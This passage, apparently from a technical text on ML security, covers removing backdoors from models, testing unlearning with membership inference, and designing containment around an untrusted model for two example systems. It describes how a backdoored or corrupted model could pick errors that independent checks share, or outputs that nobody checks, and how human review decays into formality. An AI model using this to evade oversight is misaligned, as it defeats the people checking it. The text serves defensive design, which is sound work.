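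Removing a backdoor from a model is a similar problem, and research on it gives reason for caution. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. Some methods reduce the threat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger, but notes that this is not a general guarantee.

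Two other findings suggest why a model may still hold data that appears to have been removed. Microsoft found that backdoored language models tend to leak fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, so traces of particular training data can stay in the weights and come out under the right prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The internal features that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it. By analogy, an unlearning method might suppress an output but leave the underlying knowledge intact. Neither study tested the removal of confidential records, so they suggest this risk but don't measure it.

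The company can use membership inference to test whether a model has unlearned the 10,000 withdrawn compounds. Suppose the attack is set to flag 1% of compounds that the model never saw. If the model has forgotten the withdrawn compounds, the attack should flag about 100 of them, give or take 20. A count of 200 would show that the model still remembers many of them. If it remembered only 20, the count would be about 120, which could easily happen by chance, and those 20 might be the partner's most valuable. The company should therefore test the most sensitive compounds separately and compare the results with those for a model retrained from scratch without them. A count far below 100 is also suspicious, because the model's unusually low confidence about certain compounds can reveal that somebody tried to erase them.

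Passing the test shows only that this attack failed. For System B, full retraining is the sensible default, and the company should promise the partner nothing weaker. Using differential privacy during training can limit how much the model retains about each compound, which leaves less to remove later. The company also has to delete old versions of the weights from its registry and backups, since unlearning changes only the copy it is applied to.

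### Treating the model as untrusted

None of these difficulties has a complete solution inside the model, so the main response is to build guarantees into the system around it instead. The designer assumes that the model may give the worst answer its interface allows, at the worst moment, and makes sure the system can tolerate that answer. It then matters less whether the cause is a backdoor, an adversarial example or an ordinary error.

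| Safeguard | System A | System B | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | Accept, reject or undecided; the gate removes the vial if the answer is late or invalid | Low, medium or high risk | A wrong answer in the right format |
| Independent checks | Hourly test vials, a second model, leak tests | Laboratory tests | Errors that the check shares with the model |
| Limited permissions | The model cannot change the threshold, the logs or its own files | The model cannot reach the internet or the training data | Harm done through permitted answers |
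| Human decisions | The quality unit releases each batch | The project team decides whether to drop a compound | Whatever people approve without looking |

Fixed outputs help System A least, because accepting a cracked vial is a valid output. Most of the protection must come from independent checks, and its strength depends on how independent they are. Suppose the model misses 1% of cracked vials and a leak test on every vial misses 2%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.02%, or one cracked vial in 5,000. If the leak test misses half of the cracks that the model misses, because fine cracks are hard for both to detect, both miss 0.5%, or 25 times as many. An attacker who knows the leak test's limits would choose fine cracks.

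The company should also send the laboratory a random sample of the compounds rejected because System B rated them as high risk. Laboratory tests will probably reveal a toxic compound wrongly rated as low risk, but chemists may drop a safe compound wrongly rated as high risk, and then nobody will ever test it. A saboteur would therefore prefer the second error. If the company tests 5% of the rejected compounds and a backdoor has caused a family of 40 to be wrongly rated as high risk, it has an 87% chance of testing at least one of them. For a family of ten the chance is only 40%, so the sample should favour compounds that chemists had expected to be safe.

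Containment is much better at limiting what a model can do than what it reveals. A chemist who runs membership inference on System B uses only permitted queries and receives only permitted answers. Protecting secrets still depends on what the company puts into the training data and how many queries it allows.

### When the model is the only check

Containment fails if no check outside the model can distinguish a good answer from a bad one. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues gives the example of a tax office that uses a model to screen returns. Auditors examine the returns the model flags, and the office approves the rest unseen. A corrupt developer would make the model pass chosen returns, because no one checks the returns it passes.

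System A has the same weakness if staff recheck only the vials it rejects. The remedy is to check the vials it accepts, as a leak test does. If no affordable test exists, the company can limit what the model decides. It could keep an older rule-based inspection machine and let the model reject vials that the machine has accepted, but never accept vials that the machine has rejected. A corrupted model could then waste good medicine or fail to catch defects that the machine missed, but it couldn't pass a vial that the machine had rejected. The company would give up the chance that the model might correct the machine's false rejections.

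Human approval can also turn into a formality. Suppose a reviewer approves 200 recommendations a day from a language-model assistant, and one in 1,000 is wrong. In a five-day week, the reviewer sees on average one error and nearly a thousand correct recommendations. It is natural to stop reading closely when errors are this rare, and the signature in the record does not show how carefully the reviewer read.

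The company can measure this by planting known errors, just as it runs known defective vials through System A. If it plants 20 a month and a reviewer catches 14, the catch rate is 70%, although with a sample of 20 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. After a year of similar results, the range narrows to roughly 64% to 76%. Staff must track every planted error and remove it before anyone acts on it. It also helps if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer, at least for a sample of cases.

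The risk assessment should then use the measured rate. A reviewer who catches 70% of ordinary errors would probably catch fewer of those an attacker designed to look plausible. If the company can't accept that miss rate for a decision that affects patients, it needs another check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention.
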